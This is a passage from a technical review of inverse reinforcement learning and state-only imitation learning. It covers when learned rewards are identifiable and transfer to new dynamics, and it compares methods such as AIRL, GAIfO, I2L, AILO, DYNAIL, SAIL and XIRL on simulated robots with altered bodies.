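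The measure exaggerates some of the differences between rewards because it evaluates each reward on the policies that reward trained. A reward that trains a policy well produces a series of clear improvements, which makes agreement easy. If the policy never improves much, successive versions differ mostly by chance, and agreement falls towards one half. A fairer measure would apply every reward to the same set of policies.

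The returns in the changed environments give more direct evidence. Policies trained on DARL's reward came close to those trained on the true reward, and did at least as well as a GAIL policy reused unchanged. None of the other learned rewards trained a working policy. Reusing even a mediocre policy would probably have been more useful than retraining on one of those rewards, so transferring the reward instead of the policy helps only if the reward is good. Luo and colleagues ran as few as three random seeds for some methods.

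### Results from 2026

*Does Latent Context Help?* (2026) compares learned rewards on ship routes in the Arctic. New agents were trained on each fixed reward and tested on goals held out from training, so the test concerns new goals more than new dynamics. Agents trained on AIRL's standard form with a state-only reward did best, reaching their goals 81 per cent of the time. Agents trained on another version of AIRL's reward succeeded 59 per cent of the time, and those trained on GAIL's discriminator 62 per cent, compared with 9 per cent for random movement. GAIL's results varied much more than AIRL's, but a discriminator can evidently be a usable reward when training stops short of the theoretical optimum.

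Policies that reached the goal didn't always follow a sensible route. When the researchers computed complete routes from the learned rewards, AIRL and a related method produced routes that were 12 to 14 times too long. Maximum causal entropy IRL, which has no discriminator, produced the most realistic routes. The paper concludes that reliable transfer depends more on the form of the reward and on stable training than on modelling hidden context, such as differences between voyages.

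Wizwand's *Inverse Reinforcement Learning on Point Maze Flipped*, an online list of benchmark scores, is less favourable to AIRL. In a transfer test dated May 2026, AIRL has a normalised score of 6, while the methods NEAR and TRIRL have 29 and 96. The maze looks like the kind in which Fu and colleagues' reward nearly matched the true one. The list gives only the scores, without the number of runs or the training settings, so it is weak evidence that AIRL's original success was fragile.

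Villin and colleagues change the demonstrations instead of the discriminator. Their method chooses the dynamics in which to watch the expert, so that the demonstrations rule out more of the wrong rewards. In a test with 100 random mazes, it needed 20 expert trajectories to match the accuracy that a fixed rotation through the mazes achieved with 100. It often chose mazes with no route to any goal. When such a maze is open, the expert wanders at random, which shows that all the squares it can reach are worth the same.

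## When do demonstrations determine a reward well enough to transfer?

Some failures of transferred rewards come from the learning algorithm. Others would remain even with a perfect algorithm and unlimited demonstrations, because different rewards can make an expert behave exactly the same. A reward is identifiable if the expert's behaviour rules out every alternative except the same reward plus a constant. In tasks that never end, adding a constant doesn't change which policy is best.

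### What one expert leaves open

Suppose the learner knows the transition law T and the expert's policy π exactly. Most of the theory assumes that the expert maximises reward plus λ times the entropy of its actions, so it takes every action sometimes and better actions more often. The learner can then infer from the action probabilities how much better one action is than another. If the expert always took the best action, the learner could infer only which action was best.

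Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove that the rewards compatible with such an expert are exactly those of the form

r(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ_{s'} T(s'|s,a) v(s'),

where v can be any function of the state. The v terms are potential shaping with the old transition law built in, like the stored advantage that misled the agent when the exits were swapped.

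This leaves one free number per state, which agrees with a simple count. With n states and k actions, the reward has nk numbers. The action probabilities in each state add up to 1, so the policy provides only n(k − 1) independent numbers, leaving n undetermined.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give an example with two states and two actions. It can be pictured as an agent that moves between an empty room and a room that gives a reward of 1 per step, and that presses one of two buttons on each step. In the first environment, the agent is in the empty room on the next step with probability 0.75, whichever button it presses.

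The reward has four unknown values, one for each button in each room. The expert's policy gives two numbers, the probability of pressing the first button in each room, and both are 0.5. From these, the learner can infer that the two buttons in a room have the same reward, but not what that reward is. The remaining unknowns are a constant added to every reward, which is harmless, and the difference between the rooms, which is all that matters in this task. The learner can't even tell the sign of that difference, because a reward of −1 for the room whose true reward is positive explains the expert's behaviour perfectly.

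### How wrong can the learned reward be?

This ambiguity is harmless as long as the reward is used in the environment where it was learned. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show this for three standard behavioural models, which are assumptions about how an expert's policy follows from its reward. The models assume, respectively, that the expert always acts optimally, that it chooses actions with probabilities that rise exponentially with their value, and that it maximises reward plus entropy. They cannot guarantee under any of these models that the reward will transfer to a new environment.

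A small calculation shows why it doesn't help if the new dynamics are close to the old ones. Suppose that driving fast makes a car slide with probability 0.10 per step on the old road and 0.11 on the new one. Now change the reward by adding 900 to every fast step that ends in a slide and subtracting 100 from every fast step that doesn't. On the old road, the changes average

0.10 × 900 − 0.90 × 100 = 0,

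so the expert behaves as before under all three models. On the new road they average

0.11 × 900 − 0.89 × 100 = 10,

so the altered reward pays an extra 10 for every fast step. Larger additions would pay more. If the two transition laws differ for every state and action, additions of this kind can even turn the learned reward into the exact negative of the true one in the new environment.

Skalse and Abate measure the error by a distance between reward functions that gives upper and lower bounds on how much an agent could lose by optimising one reward when the other is true. The exact negative of the true reward is as wrong as a reward can be on this scale, and two transition laws can permit this error even when the difference between them is arbitrarily small.

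The same problem arises without any transfer if the learner's model of the expert's environment is slightly wrong, for example if it assumes that cars slide 10 per cent of the time when the true figure is 11. Skalse and Abate find that mild errors in the assumed transition law or discount factor can cause very large errors in the inferred reward. When the expert is a person, the behavioural model is also only approximate. Most methods assume that people discount future rewards exponentially, but psychological studies suggest that they discount hyperbolically.

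These results are compatible with AIRL's success in Fu and colleagues' maze because they concern the worst reward that fits the demonstrations, while a learning algorithm returns only one of the many that fit. AIRL's state-only reward could not include a bonus for a slide during one particular manoeuvre, and a simple reward for being near the goal was roughly correct. Success on one task is evidence that the algorithm's inductive bias suits that task, but many bad rewards may still have fit the demonstrations.

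### A second expert in a different environment

A second expert with the same reward can remove the ambiguity if it acts under a different transition law or discounts the future differently. Each expert gives its own version of Cao and colleagues' formula. Since the reward is the same in both, the right-hand sides must be equal for every state and action:

v₁(s) − γ Σ_{s'} T₁(s'|s,a) v₁(s') − v₂(s) + γ Σ_{s'} T₂(s'|s,a) v₂(s') = λ log π₂(a|s) − λ log π₁(a|s).

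The learner knows everything here except v₁ and v₂. With |S| states and |A| actions, it has |S||A| equations for 2|S| unknown numbers. Cao and colleagues proved that the equations determine the reward up to a constant if the environments differ enough. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) turned this into a test that a computer can carry out. The equations determine the reward up to a constant if and only if the matrix of coefficients has rank 2|S| − 1, one less than the number of unknowns.

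The two rooms give four equations in four unknowns. In Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's second environment, the agent is in the empty room on the next step with probability 0.25, or 0.25 + β if it presses the first button while in the empty room. If β is 0, both buttons in a room give the same equation, so only two of the four are independent. If β is above 0, a third is independent, and three are enough for the reward to transfer. The second expert then slightly avoids the first button, which shows that the empty room is worse.

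Rolland and colleagues found that the condition held in all 100 of their randomly generated pairs of environments with 18 states and 5 actions. It also held on a 100-square grid where the environments differed only in how often a move went astray.

Some rewards can't be identified from any number of experts. For example, if the wind blows regardless of what the agent does, a bonus for windy days changes none of its decisions, so demonstrations can't reveal it. Failing to recover such a bonus does no harm, so Rolland and colleagues give a weaker condition for transfer. Every reward that fits the experts in two environments also produces an optimal policy in a third if watching an expert there would reveal nothing more about the reward.

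On a windy grid, four experts who had faced different wind patterns were enough for the learned reward to transfer to any other pattern. In an economic model of a company's investment decisions, the matrix for two experts had rank 552, below the 799 needed to identify the reward, but the learned reward still transferred to a version with much larger random shocks to productivity.

### Finite demonstrations need larger differences

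The rank condition assumes that the learner knows the experts' policies exactly. Cao and colleagues had already warned that estimation errors matter a great deal when the equations are nearly dependent, and Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour use the two rooms to show how bad the results can be.

With β = 0.01, λ = 1 and γ = 0.9, the second expert presses the second button in the empty room about 50.2 per cent of the time. If the room with the reward gave −1, the share would be about 49.8 per cent. After 10,000 recorded visits to the empty room, the standard error of the observed share is 0.5 percentage points, so the learner can easily get the sign of the reward wrong even though the rank condition holds.

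Now use the reversed reward in a new environment, where the first button keeps the agent in the empty room and the second takes it to the paying room for good. An agent trained on the reversed reward leaves the empty room with a probability of only about 4 per cent per step. Averaged over the two possible starting rooms, it loses about 4.81 out of a possible 16.2, including the bonus for random actions. (The transition formula printed with the example describes a slightly different environment, but the published loss of 4.81 fits this one.)

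Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour replace the yes-or-no rank condition with an angle. For each transition law, some changes to the reward leave the expert's behaviour the same, and these changes form a subspace, the higher-dimensional equivalent of a line or plane. Two such subspaces always share the direction that adds the same constant to the reward everywhere. The rank condition holds when they share no other direction. The second principal angle, θ₂, measures how close they come to sharing another. In the two-room example, θ₂ is about 0.4 degrees for β = 0.01 and 36 degrees for β = 0.75, the largest possible value.

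Suppose that both experts' policies come within ε̂ of the best possible score under the learned reward. A policy trained on that reward then loses at most

ε = ε̂ / (c sin²(θ₂/2))

in any new dynamics, where c depends on the size of the problem, the range of the rewards and the randomness of the experts. For the same c and ε̂, raising β from 0.01 to 0.75 makes this limit about 9,000 times tighter.

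Even so, the bound is far too loose to certify a real robot. For experts with ordinary entropy, 1/c contains a factor that grows exponentially with the planning horizon. With rewards up to 1, λ = 1 and γ = 0.9, that factor is e²⁰, nearly 500 million. The bound is more useful for comparing pairs of environments than for predicting a loss.

With one expert, the guarantee covers only small changes in the dynamics. Its limit on the loss is proportional to the larger of two terms. The first shrinks as the learned reward explains the expert better. The second is

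D² sin²(θ_max),

where θ_max is the largest principal angle between the old and new transition laws, and D is the greatest distance between any two rewards that the learner considers possible. More demonstrations can't reduce this second term. It is small when the laws are close, whereas two experts are most informative when their laws are far apart.

The guarantee for nearby dynamics depends on D, so it is consistent with the sliding car, where a change of one percentage point did great damage. That damage came from adding 900 to a step, which a learner restricted to moderate rewards would never do.

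Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour tested the theory on a grid where one expert faced a north wind and the other an east wind. Stronger winds made the angle larger, and the learned reward transferred better both to a south wind and to a windless grid where each movement command had a different effect. They used from a thousand to a million demonstrations per expert.

### Could one expert be enough after all?

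Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024), in *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, are more optimistic about AIRL, which learns from a single expert. They assume that the true reward depends only on the state, which removes many of the alternatives. They also let the discount factor approach 1. Let P be the matrix that gives the probability of moving from each state to each other state when the expert is acting, and I the identity matrix. They claim that AIRL finds the reward up to a constant if

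rank(P − I) = |S| − 1.

Since P is usually unknown, the analysis treats it as random, with each row drawn uniformly from all probability distributions over the next state. The singular values of P − I measure how strongly the matrix stretches different directions. One of them is 0, and random matrix theory shows that all the others get close to 1 as the number of states grows, so the condition holds with high probability.

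The two-room example shows that this condition isn't sufficient. In the first environment, both rows of P are (0.75, 0.25), so P − I has rank 1, as required. The true reward depends only on the room, yet its negative explains the expert's behavior equally well. P averages over the expert's actions, so it doesn't indicate whether different actions have different effects. The proof solves its equations only for the case in which the learned reward has no error, so it assumes what it needs to prove. The example also satisfies the linking condition in AIRL's theorem, so that condition isn't sufficient either when transitions are random.

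Rolland and colleagues take the correct condition for a state-only reward and one expert from Cao and colleagues. Each other action's transition matrix is subtracted from the first action's, and the matrix formed by stacking these differences must have rank |S| − 1. In the first two-room environment every difference is zero, so the condition is not met, as it should be.

Random worlds like those Zhang and colleagues describe would also nearly always pass the correct test, provided each action had its own random matrix. But expert demonstrations in these worlds would reveal little about the reward. With 2,500 states, every action scatters the agent over almost the whole world, so the expected value of the next state typically differs between two actions by only about 3 per cent of the spread in values across states.

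Physical control tasks don't resemble these worlds. A simulated ant can move only to states close to its current one, so almost every entry in its transition matrix is zero. The proof allows for zeros caused by obstacles, but only in a small proportion of the rows, a restriction that Zhang and colleagues acknowledge.

Their experiments support AIRL better than their theory does. They learned rewards with PPO, then trained new policies on those rewards with SAC. They tested three transfers between mazes, one to the disabled ant, and one to an ant with legs twice as long. In all five, the new policies scored close to policies trained with SAC on the true reward. Rewards learned with SAC transferred poorly. Each result covers five random seeds, and the paper plots the scores without listing them.

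For the disabled ant, this is much better than the roughly 13 per cent that Ni and colleagues' reward appeared to achieve with SAC. So a single expert can be enough in practice on some tasks, and the choice of reinforcement-learning algorithm matters. The paper attributes SAC's poor rewards to the variance of importance weights, which correct for data from older policies. Standard SAC doesn't use them, so the reason for the poor rewards is still unclear.

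### Choosing where to ask for demonstrations

If demonstrations are needed in several environments, someone has to choose the environments. A laboratory can often change an object's mass or a surface's friction easily, but every demonstration takes a skilled operator's time. Villin and colleagues let the learner choose from a fixed set of environments, in two phases.

In the first phase, the learner collects demonstrations in each environment in turn until it has a rough estimate of the reward. In the second, it calculates how strongly the expert's behaviour in each environment would respond to changes in the reward, and compares this with the information it already has. Suppose past demonstrations provide 100 units of information about the value of speed and 1 unit about the penalty for turning. An environment that adds 10 units about speed increases the information about speed by a tenth,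 while one that adds 2 units about turning triples the information about turning. The learner therefore collects a demonstration in the environment that reveals more about turning.

After the first phase, the worst loss over the available environments is guaranteed to fall roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations. The rate depends on how many independent features of the reward the learner can identify, but not on how many environments are available. In other environments, the learner may incur a further loss from features it can't identify in any of the available ones, and more demonstrations in the available environments won't reduce that loss.

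The guarantee assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the learner knows how random the expert is. The required length of the first phase depends on the true reward, so the learner can't calculate it. Villin and colleagues instead set it to a third of the demonstrations. The fivefold reduction in their maze experiment, from 100 trajectories to 20, came from a version without the first phase, so the guarantee doesn't cover it. The two-phase version caught up after about 60 trajectories.

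Their tests in small random worlds help separate the benefit of varied demonstrations from that of a better selection method. The four learners below fitted rewards in the same way and received 100 trajectories each. The scores are worst-case losses over 1,000 unseen dynamics, multiplied by 100, so lower is better. All ten environments differed from one another to a similar degree in the evenly varied set, while some were much more alike than others in the unevenly varied set.

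| Source of demonstrations | Evenly varied set | Unevenly varied set |
|---|---|---|
| One environment | 18.2 | 24.4 |
| Ten environments in rotation | 3.2 | 19.6 |
| Two-phase selection | 2.9 | 13.6 |
| Active selection from the start | 2.9 | 12.6 |

In the evenly varied set, rotating through the environments removed 83 per cent of the loss, and active selection improved only slightly on that. In the unevenly varied set, rotation removed only 20 per cent, because many demonstrations came from environments that added little new information. Using active selection from the start cut the remaining loss by about a third.

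A team that can change its training environment should therefore start by collecting demonstrations under clearly different dynamics. A better learning algorithm can make fuller use of the demonstrations, but it can't recover information that they don't contain. If the team can't change the environment, it has to supply the missing information as an assumption about the reward. In the investment model, Rolland and colleagues could identify the reward exactly after assuming that it was a weighted sum of three known quantities: the company's sales, its existing capital and its new investment.

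## Can a learner with different dynamics or a different body imitate from states alone?

A learned reward is one way to carry a task over to new dynamics. Another is to record only the states the expert passes through and let the learner find its own commands for reaching them. The learner practises with its own dynamics or body, so these experiments test learning when either differs from the expert's.

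Suppose an expert robot jumps a one-metre gap with a motor command of 0.5, and the learner's motors are half as strong. The learner needs a command of 1.0, because 0.5 would carry it only half a metre. Ordinary GAIL matches state-action pairs, so its discriminator would penalise the 1.0 command, which the expert never used at the edge of the gap. GAIL from observation (GAIfO), the state-only version by Torabi and colleagues, compares pairs of successive states instead. The expert's recordings include a jump from the near side to the far side, so GAIfO rewards the learner for landing there, whatever command it uses.

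Simulated robots have the same difficulty. *State-only Imitation with Transition Dynamics Mismatch* tested the expert's own policy, unchanged, on the four-legged Ant at half the normal gravity. The policy performed poorly, so even a perfect copy of it would have done so too.

### When the learner can't make the expert's moves

GAIfO can give the learner no useful training signal if no command lets it reproduce the expert's transitions. For example, in a corridor of nine cells numbered 0 to 8, an expert that moves two cells per step makes the transitions (0,2), (2,4), (4,6) and (6,8). A learner that moves at most one cell per step can make transitions such as (0,1) and (1,2), but none of the expert's. A perfect discriminator can therefore tell all the learner's transitions from the expert's. In Ho and Ermon's convention, its output D is 1 for all the learner's transitions, so the training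 signal, log D, is 0 whether the learner walks towards the goal or stands still.

The table compares three learners with the expert. Each learner's run contains nine positions, and every visit counts equally. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is at most log 2 (about 0.69), which it reaches when two distributions don't overlap. The Wasserstein distance is the average number of cells the learner's visits would have to move to match the expert's.

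| Learner's behaviour | Divergence between transitions | Divergence between single states | Wasserstein distance between states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays in cell 0 | 0.69 | 0.42 | 4.0 |
| Walks to cell 4 and stops | 0.69 | 0.27 | 1.4 |
| Walks to cell 8 | 0.69 | 0.19 | 0.4 |

The learner can visit the expert's cells but can't jump between them, so matching single states rewards walking while matching transitions does not.

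Single states have a drawback too, because they omit the order and speed of events. *State Alignment-based Imitation Learning* (Liu, Ling and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of an expert that repeats a movement 100 times and a learner that repeats it 10 times. Both spend about the same share of their time in each position.

Real discriminators don't separate transitions as sharply as the one in the corridor example. A neural network trained for a limited time responds similarly to similar inputs, so it may score the step (0,1) higher than standing still because (0,1) is closer to the expert's (0,2). GAIfO can then learn something from expert transitions that the learner can't copy exactly. A more powerful discriminator would remove this accidental benefit.

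*Learning Feasibility to Imitate Demonstrators with Different Dynamics* (2021) points out that even standard state-only methods assume that the demonstrator and imitator share dynamics. This is easy to miss because researchers often recommend state-only imitation for mismatched bodies. The survey *Learning from Observation* (2025) still lists the assumption that the imitator can achieve every expert transition as a main limitation of earlier work.

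### Imitating the learner's own best runs

*State-only Imitation with Transition Dynamics Mismatch* describes indirect imitation learning (I2L), in which the learner imitates a buffer of five of its own runs, chosen for their resemblance to the expert's. The learner can certainly reach this target because it produced those runs itself.

A critic network ranks the runs. It estimates the Wasserstein distance between the states in the buffer and those in the demonstration by giving each state a number, which is higher for states the expert visits more often than the buffered runs do. A run's score is the average of these numbers over its states. A new run replaces the worst run in the buffer if it scores higher. Meanwhile, an AIRL discriminator compares the learner's current behaviour with the buffer, and the learner trains to match the buffered runs.

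In the corridor, the first runs might wander around cells 0 and 1. A run that happens to reach cell 3 would enter the buffer, and the learner would imitate it. From there the learner would sometimes reach cell 5, and that run would replace an older one. The learner can make every transition in the buffer, so even a perfect discriminator can't distinguish the learner's transitions from the buffer's indefinitely.

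The mathematical argument uses a lower bound. Write ρ* for the expert's occupancy measure, ρ_B for the buffer's, and f for the function that the AIRL discriminator learns. If f has Lipschitz constant L, then

E_{ρ*}[f] ≥ E_{ρ_B}[f] − L · W(ρ*, ρ_B),

where W is the Wasserstein distance. Raising the right-hand side means fitting f to the buffer, whose actions are known, while moving the buffer closer to the expert. The bound concerns state-action pairs, but the recordings contain no actions, so in practice the critic compares only states.

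The tests used a single demonstration of 1,000 states from the standard simulation. The learner then trained with the same dynamics, half the gravity, twice the body density or three times the joint friction. With the same dynamics, I2L scored 4,107 on Walker2d and state-only GAIL, whose discriminator takes single states as input, scored 3,711, compared with 6,200 for the expert, but on HalfCheetah state-only GAIL did better, scoring 5,974 to I2L's 5,240. The next table compares I2L with GAIfO, with scores averaged over eight training runs.

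| Body | GAIfO, same dynamics | GAIfO, half gravity | GAIfO, double density | I2L, same dynamics | I2L, half gravity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 5,082 | 1,518 | −234 | 5,240 | 4,155 |
| Walker2d | 3,122 | 2,995 | 378 | 4,107 | 3,547 |
| Hopper | 2,121 | 1,683 | 440 | 2,751 | 2,566 |
| Ant | 3,452 | 594 | 3,667 | 3,320 | 1,617 |

At half gravity, I2L retained 79 per cent of its score on HalfCheetah, and GAIfO retained 30 per cent. On Ant, I2L retained 49 per cent and GAIfO 17 per cent. On Walker2d, GAIfO retained 96 per cent and I2L 86 per cent, but I2L still scored higher.

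I2L also scored higher than GAIL on single states under two other changes. On HalfCheetah with double density, I2L scored 3,975, while GAIL on single states fell from 5,974 to 923. On Hopper with triple friction, I2L scored 2,084, while GAIL on single states fell from 2,130 to 810. GAIfO, which compares transitions, scored 876 there, so comparing single states instead didn't reliably help. A heavier body moves at different speeds and with different joint angles, which a discriminator can also detect from single states.

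Some changes did not lower GAIfO's score. It scored slightly higher on Ant with doubled density than with the original density, and it scored 3,858 on Walker2d with tripled friction, compared with 3,122 with the expert's dynamics. The size of a physical change evidently does not predict well how much it disrupts imitation.

### An advisor for the next step

Gangwani, Zhou and Peng (2022), in *Imitation Learning from Observations under Transition Model Disparity*, build the attainable target differently. They train an additional policy, the advisor, which chooses actions under the learner's dynamics but only in states from the expert's recordings. In each of those states, the advisor is trained to choose the action that leads closest to the expert's next state. They then train the learner until its state-action pairs resemble the advisor's.

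At cell 0 in the corridor, the expert's next position is cell 2. The advisor can't get there in one step, so it recommends moving to cell 1. It gives the same kind of advice at cells 2, 4 and 6. It has no advice for the odd-numbered cells, but the learner finds from experience that continuing from cell 1 brings it back to a state where the advice applies.

The method needs a measure of closeness that still works when an exact match is impossible. Gangwani and colleagues take a network with fixed random weights and train another network to reproduce its outputs on the expert's transitions. The two networks agree on those transitions and increasingly disagree on transitions that look different. The advisor's reward is

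r(s,s') = exp( −λ ‖f(s,s') − f₀(s,s')‖² ),

where f₀ is the fixed network and f the trained one. It is close to 1 for a transition like the expert's and falls gradually towards 0. The advisor learns from the learner's practice runs, so nobody has to place the robot in each of the expert's states.

Gangwani and colleagues tested the method, AILO, on five simulated bodies. In each test, the learner had twice the expert's mass, half its gravity or twice its joint friction. They divided the learner's score by the expert's score in the expert's own world. The table averages their results over the three changes. VAIL, the GAIL variant with a restricted discriminator, here compares single states. BCO (behavioural cloning from observation) clones from states alone by inferring the missing actions. The last column shows ordinary reinforcement learning on the true reward in the learner's world.

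| Body | BCO | GAIfO | VAIL | I2L | AILO | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.84 |
| Walker2d | 0.04 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.93 |
| Hopper | 0.10 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Ant | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.87 |
| Humanoid | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.50 |

AILO has the highest average on every body, but its lead over I2L is mostly small, and neither method is best in all 15 combinations of body and change. GAIfO did best on Walker2d with low gravity, scoring 0.86. On Ant with low gravity, no imitation method scored above 0.13, but reinforcement learning on the true reward reached 0.75, which shows that the learner could have walked there and that the failure lies in the imitation methods.

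Performance also depends on how far the dynamics differ. When Gangwani and colleagues gradually increased the learner's mass or friction on Walker2d, AILO's score fell more slowly than GAIfO's.

The advisor looks only one step ahead, so it could mislead a learner that can't follow the expert's route. If the expert jumps over a fence and the learner can't, the closest available next state may be right up against the fence. To go around it, the learner would first have to move away from the recorded states.

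### Correcting for the change while keeping the actions

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamics Adapted Imitation Learning*, keep the expert's actions and adjust the reward for the difference in dynamics. Write T_E for the transition law under which the expert performed and T_L for the learner's. Their method, DYNAIL, adds a multiple of

Φ(s,a,s') = log T_E(s'|s,a) − log T_L(s'|s,a)

to an AIRL-style reward. The correction is negative when an outcome is more likely for the learner than it was for the expert.

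Suppose a fast turn makes the expert's car skid 5 per cent of the time and the learner's car 20 per cent. For the learner, a skid then gets a correction of log(0.05/0.20), or −1.39, and a clean turn gets log(0.95/0.80), or +0.17. The average correction for a fast turn is −0.14. A slow turn that has the same effect in both cars gets a correction of zero. The correction therefore steers the learner towards actions that have roughly the effect they had for the expert.

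Neither transition law is known, but two classifiers can estimate the correction. One distinguishes the expert's triples of state, action and next state from the learner's. The other does so from the state and action alone. Subtracting the second classifier's log-odds from the first's leaves the difference due to the dynamics.

The derivation assumes that anything that can happen to the learner could also have happened to the expert. The corridor breaks this assumption because the command "forward" never moved the expert by exactly one cell. The exact correction for every forward step is therefore minus infinity, while standing still incurs no penalty. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that deterministic simulators break the assumption in the same way. In practice they limit the correction to between −5 and 5, so its success in those simulators is an experimental finding that the theory doesn't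 guarantee.

Liu and colleagues recorded 40 expert runs on an ordinary Ant and trained learners on the same Ant and on versions with one or two crippled legs. All the methods, including BC, learned the task well on the ordinary Ant. With crippled legs, DYNAIL did better than BC, AIRL, state-only AIRL and GAIfO, and the gap grew with the number of crippled legs. BC was the only method that had no practice with the damaged body. DYNAIL also led on five other tasks, including a quadruped on a slippery floor and a humanoid with a broken abdominal joint. The paper plots these results over 20 trials but does not list the scores.

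On a HalfCheetah with an obstacle behind it, DYNAIL did better than reinforcement learning on the true reward. That reward favoured running in either direction, and running backwards is easier to learn, so the reinforcement learner tended to back into the obstacle. The demonstrations showed running forwards, which guided DYNAIL's learner away from running backwards.

### Altered ants and a point that teaches an ant

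All these methods assume that the expert and learner share a state representation. SAIL, the state-alignment method of Liu, Ling and colleagues, starts from the same assumption but can be relaxed to require only a few shared measurements.

SAIL combines a local target with a global one. The local target comes from a network that learns from the recordings to predict the next state. An inverse model, trained on the learner's own movements, then computes the command that would lead there. The predictor is a variational autoencoder, which adds randomness during training so that neighbouring states lead to nearly the same prediction. If the learner drifts slightly off the expert's path, the predicted next state is still on the path, and the inverse model supplies a correction. The global target comes from a Wasserstein critic, which rewards the learner for visiting the same states as the expert.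 This helps when the learner has strayed too far for the predictor to be reliable.

The researchers recorded experts on a standard Ant and Swimmer, then trained learners with altered bodies. The heavy and light versions had different densities, and the heavy Ant also had twice the motor gearing. The disabled Ant had front legs a quarter shorter, and the disabled Swimmer had different proportions. The experts scored 6,157 on the standard Ant and 333 on the standard Swimmer.

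| Learner's body | BC | GAIL | AIRL | SAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disabled Swimmer | 249 | 228 | 283 | 288 |
| Light Swimmer | 278 | −4 | 68 | 343 |
| Heavy Swimmer | 256 | 255 | 301 | 286 |
| Disabled Ant | 1,042 | −1,034 | −3,253 | 3,306 |
| Heavy Ant | 551 | −1,089 | −62 | 5,608 |
| Light Ant | 4,937 | −972 | −626 | 4,335 |

BC beat GAIL on all six bodies, though by only one point on the heavy Swimmer, even though GAIL could practise with the altered body and BC couldn't. This is the clearest result in BC's favour under changed dynamics, but the study's GAIL runs were weak in general. On an unchanged HalfCheetah with 50 demonstrations, GAIL scored −176 and BC scored 4,813. Something other than the change may therefore explain part of GAIL's poor performance on the altered bodies.

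BC did surprisingly well on the light Ant, which has a tenth of the usual density. It copied the expert's commands without any practice, yet it scored 80 per cent of what the expert had scored on the standard body, and it outscored SAIL. An expert's commands can be useful to a learner with a different body if they produce a similar gait.

In a further experiment, the expert was a point that slid through a U-shaped maze, and the learner was an Ant. The Ant could not use the point's commands because the point has no legs. Both bodies have a position on the floor, though, and SAIL's designers specified which two of the 30 numbers in the Ant's state gave it. The predictor predicted the next position along the point's route, and the Ant's inverse model produced leg commands to reach it. After a million training steps, the Ant reached the far side of the maze 80 per cent of the time.

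### Comparing shapes, or using old data

Sometimes the designer can't name any shared measurement. Gromov-Wasserstein imitation, which Fickinger and colleagues introduced in 2021, compares only distances within each body's own state space. Let μ_ij be how strongly the method pairs the expert's state x_i with the learner's state y_j. The mismatch is the smallest possible value of

Σ | d_E(x_i, x_k) − d_L(y_j, y_l) |² μ_ij μ_kl

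over all pairings μ and all i, j, k and l. If two of the expert's states are 3 units apart, their partners in the learner's space should also be about 3 units apart. The method assumes that good behaviour has the same geometric shape in both bodies.

Gromov-Wasserstein imitation can't distinguish a maze from its mirror image, because the two have identical internal distances. A learner could therefore match the expert perfectly and still turn towards the wrong exit. Liu, Liu and colleagues also criticise the method for comparing whole runs, which makes its estimates noisy. DYNAIL outperformed it on the crippled Ants, but those learners shared the expert's state description, so the comparison didn't test the method in its intended setting, where the two descriptions differ.

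SMODICE (2022) needs a shared state description but no practice by the learner. It starts from a store of earlier movements by the learner's body, good and bad. It gives more weight to movements that would bring the learner's state visits closer to the expert's, then clones the stored actions with those weights. In the corridor, it would favour steps towards cell 8 over steps back towards cell 0. The store has to cover the route well, because the learner can't fill a gap by trying something new.

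### Learning what progress looks like

Videos of other people and robots rarely come with a shared state description. *XIRL* (Zakka, Zeng and colleagues, 2021) learns to recognise progress on a task from videos of several different bodies.

The training works by matching frames between videos. The algorithm takes a frame from one video, finds the most similar moment in a second video, and then looks for the moment in the first video that most resembles this match. If it started at frame 30 and returned to frame 34, the penalty is (34 − 30)², or 16. An image network φ learns to keep these penalties small. To do so, it has to represent how far the task has advanced, since the bodies in the two videos look different. The reward for a new robot is then

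r(s) = −‖φ(s) − g‖² / κ,

where g is the average representation of the videos' final frames and κ sets the scale. The reward rises as the scene comes to look more like a finished task.

XIRL needs no hand-matched frames and no labels for which body appears in each video. *Representation Alignment from Human Feedback for Cross-Embodiment Reward Learning from Mixed-Quality Demonstrations* (2024) states that XIRL assumes every video shows the same task and every attempt succeeds. A failed attempt would distort g, because its last frame doesn't show a finished task.

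Zakka and colleagues adapted the MAGICAL benchmark into a sweeping task, in which a simulated robot pushes three pieces of debris into a marked area. The four bodies were sticks of three lengths and a round robot with a gripper. The long stick could sweep all three pieces at once. The gripper often moved them one at a time, and its demonstrations took more than twice as long. In each test, XIRL learned a reward from 1,000 video demonstrations by each of three bodies. The fourth body then trained on that reward by reinforcement learning.

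The agent with the new body learned considerably faster with XIRL's reward than with the other learned rewards, which included a classifier of finished scenes. In some cases it learned faster than with the true reward, which arrives only at the end of an episode. In another experiment, videos of people pushing an object provided the reward for a simulated robot arm. The arm again learned faster with XIRL than with an earlier method that needed hand-labelled pairs of human and robot frames. Zakka and colleagues averaged their learning curves over five seeds. They didn't compare XIRL with BC or GAIL, or train a real robot.

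XIRL relies on every body passing through recognisable stages in the same order. It can ignore differences in strategy that happen between those stages, which GAIfO would try to copy. But it needs a large and varied set of videos, whereas I2L worked from a single demonstration.

### Discarding movements the robot can't make

Human demonstrations often mix movements that a robot can copy with others that it can't. Takebayashi, Perantoni and colleagues (2026), in *Experience-Based Feasibility-Aware Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation under Embodiment Mismatch*, let GAIfO learn mainly from the possible ones. A second network learns to reconstruct transitions that the robot has made itself. It reconstructs familiar movements well and unfamiliar ones badly, so its error e on a demonstrated transition is a rough test of whether the robot could make that movement. The transition's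 weight in the discriminator's training is

(e_high − e) / (e_high − e_low),

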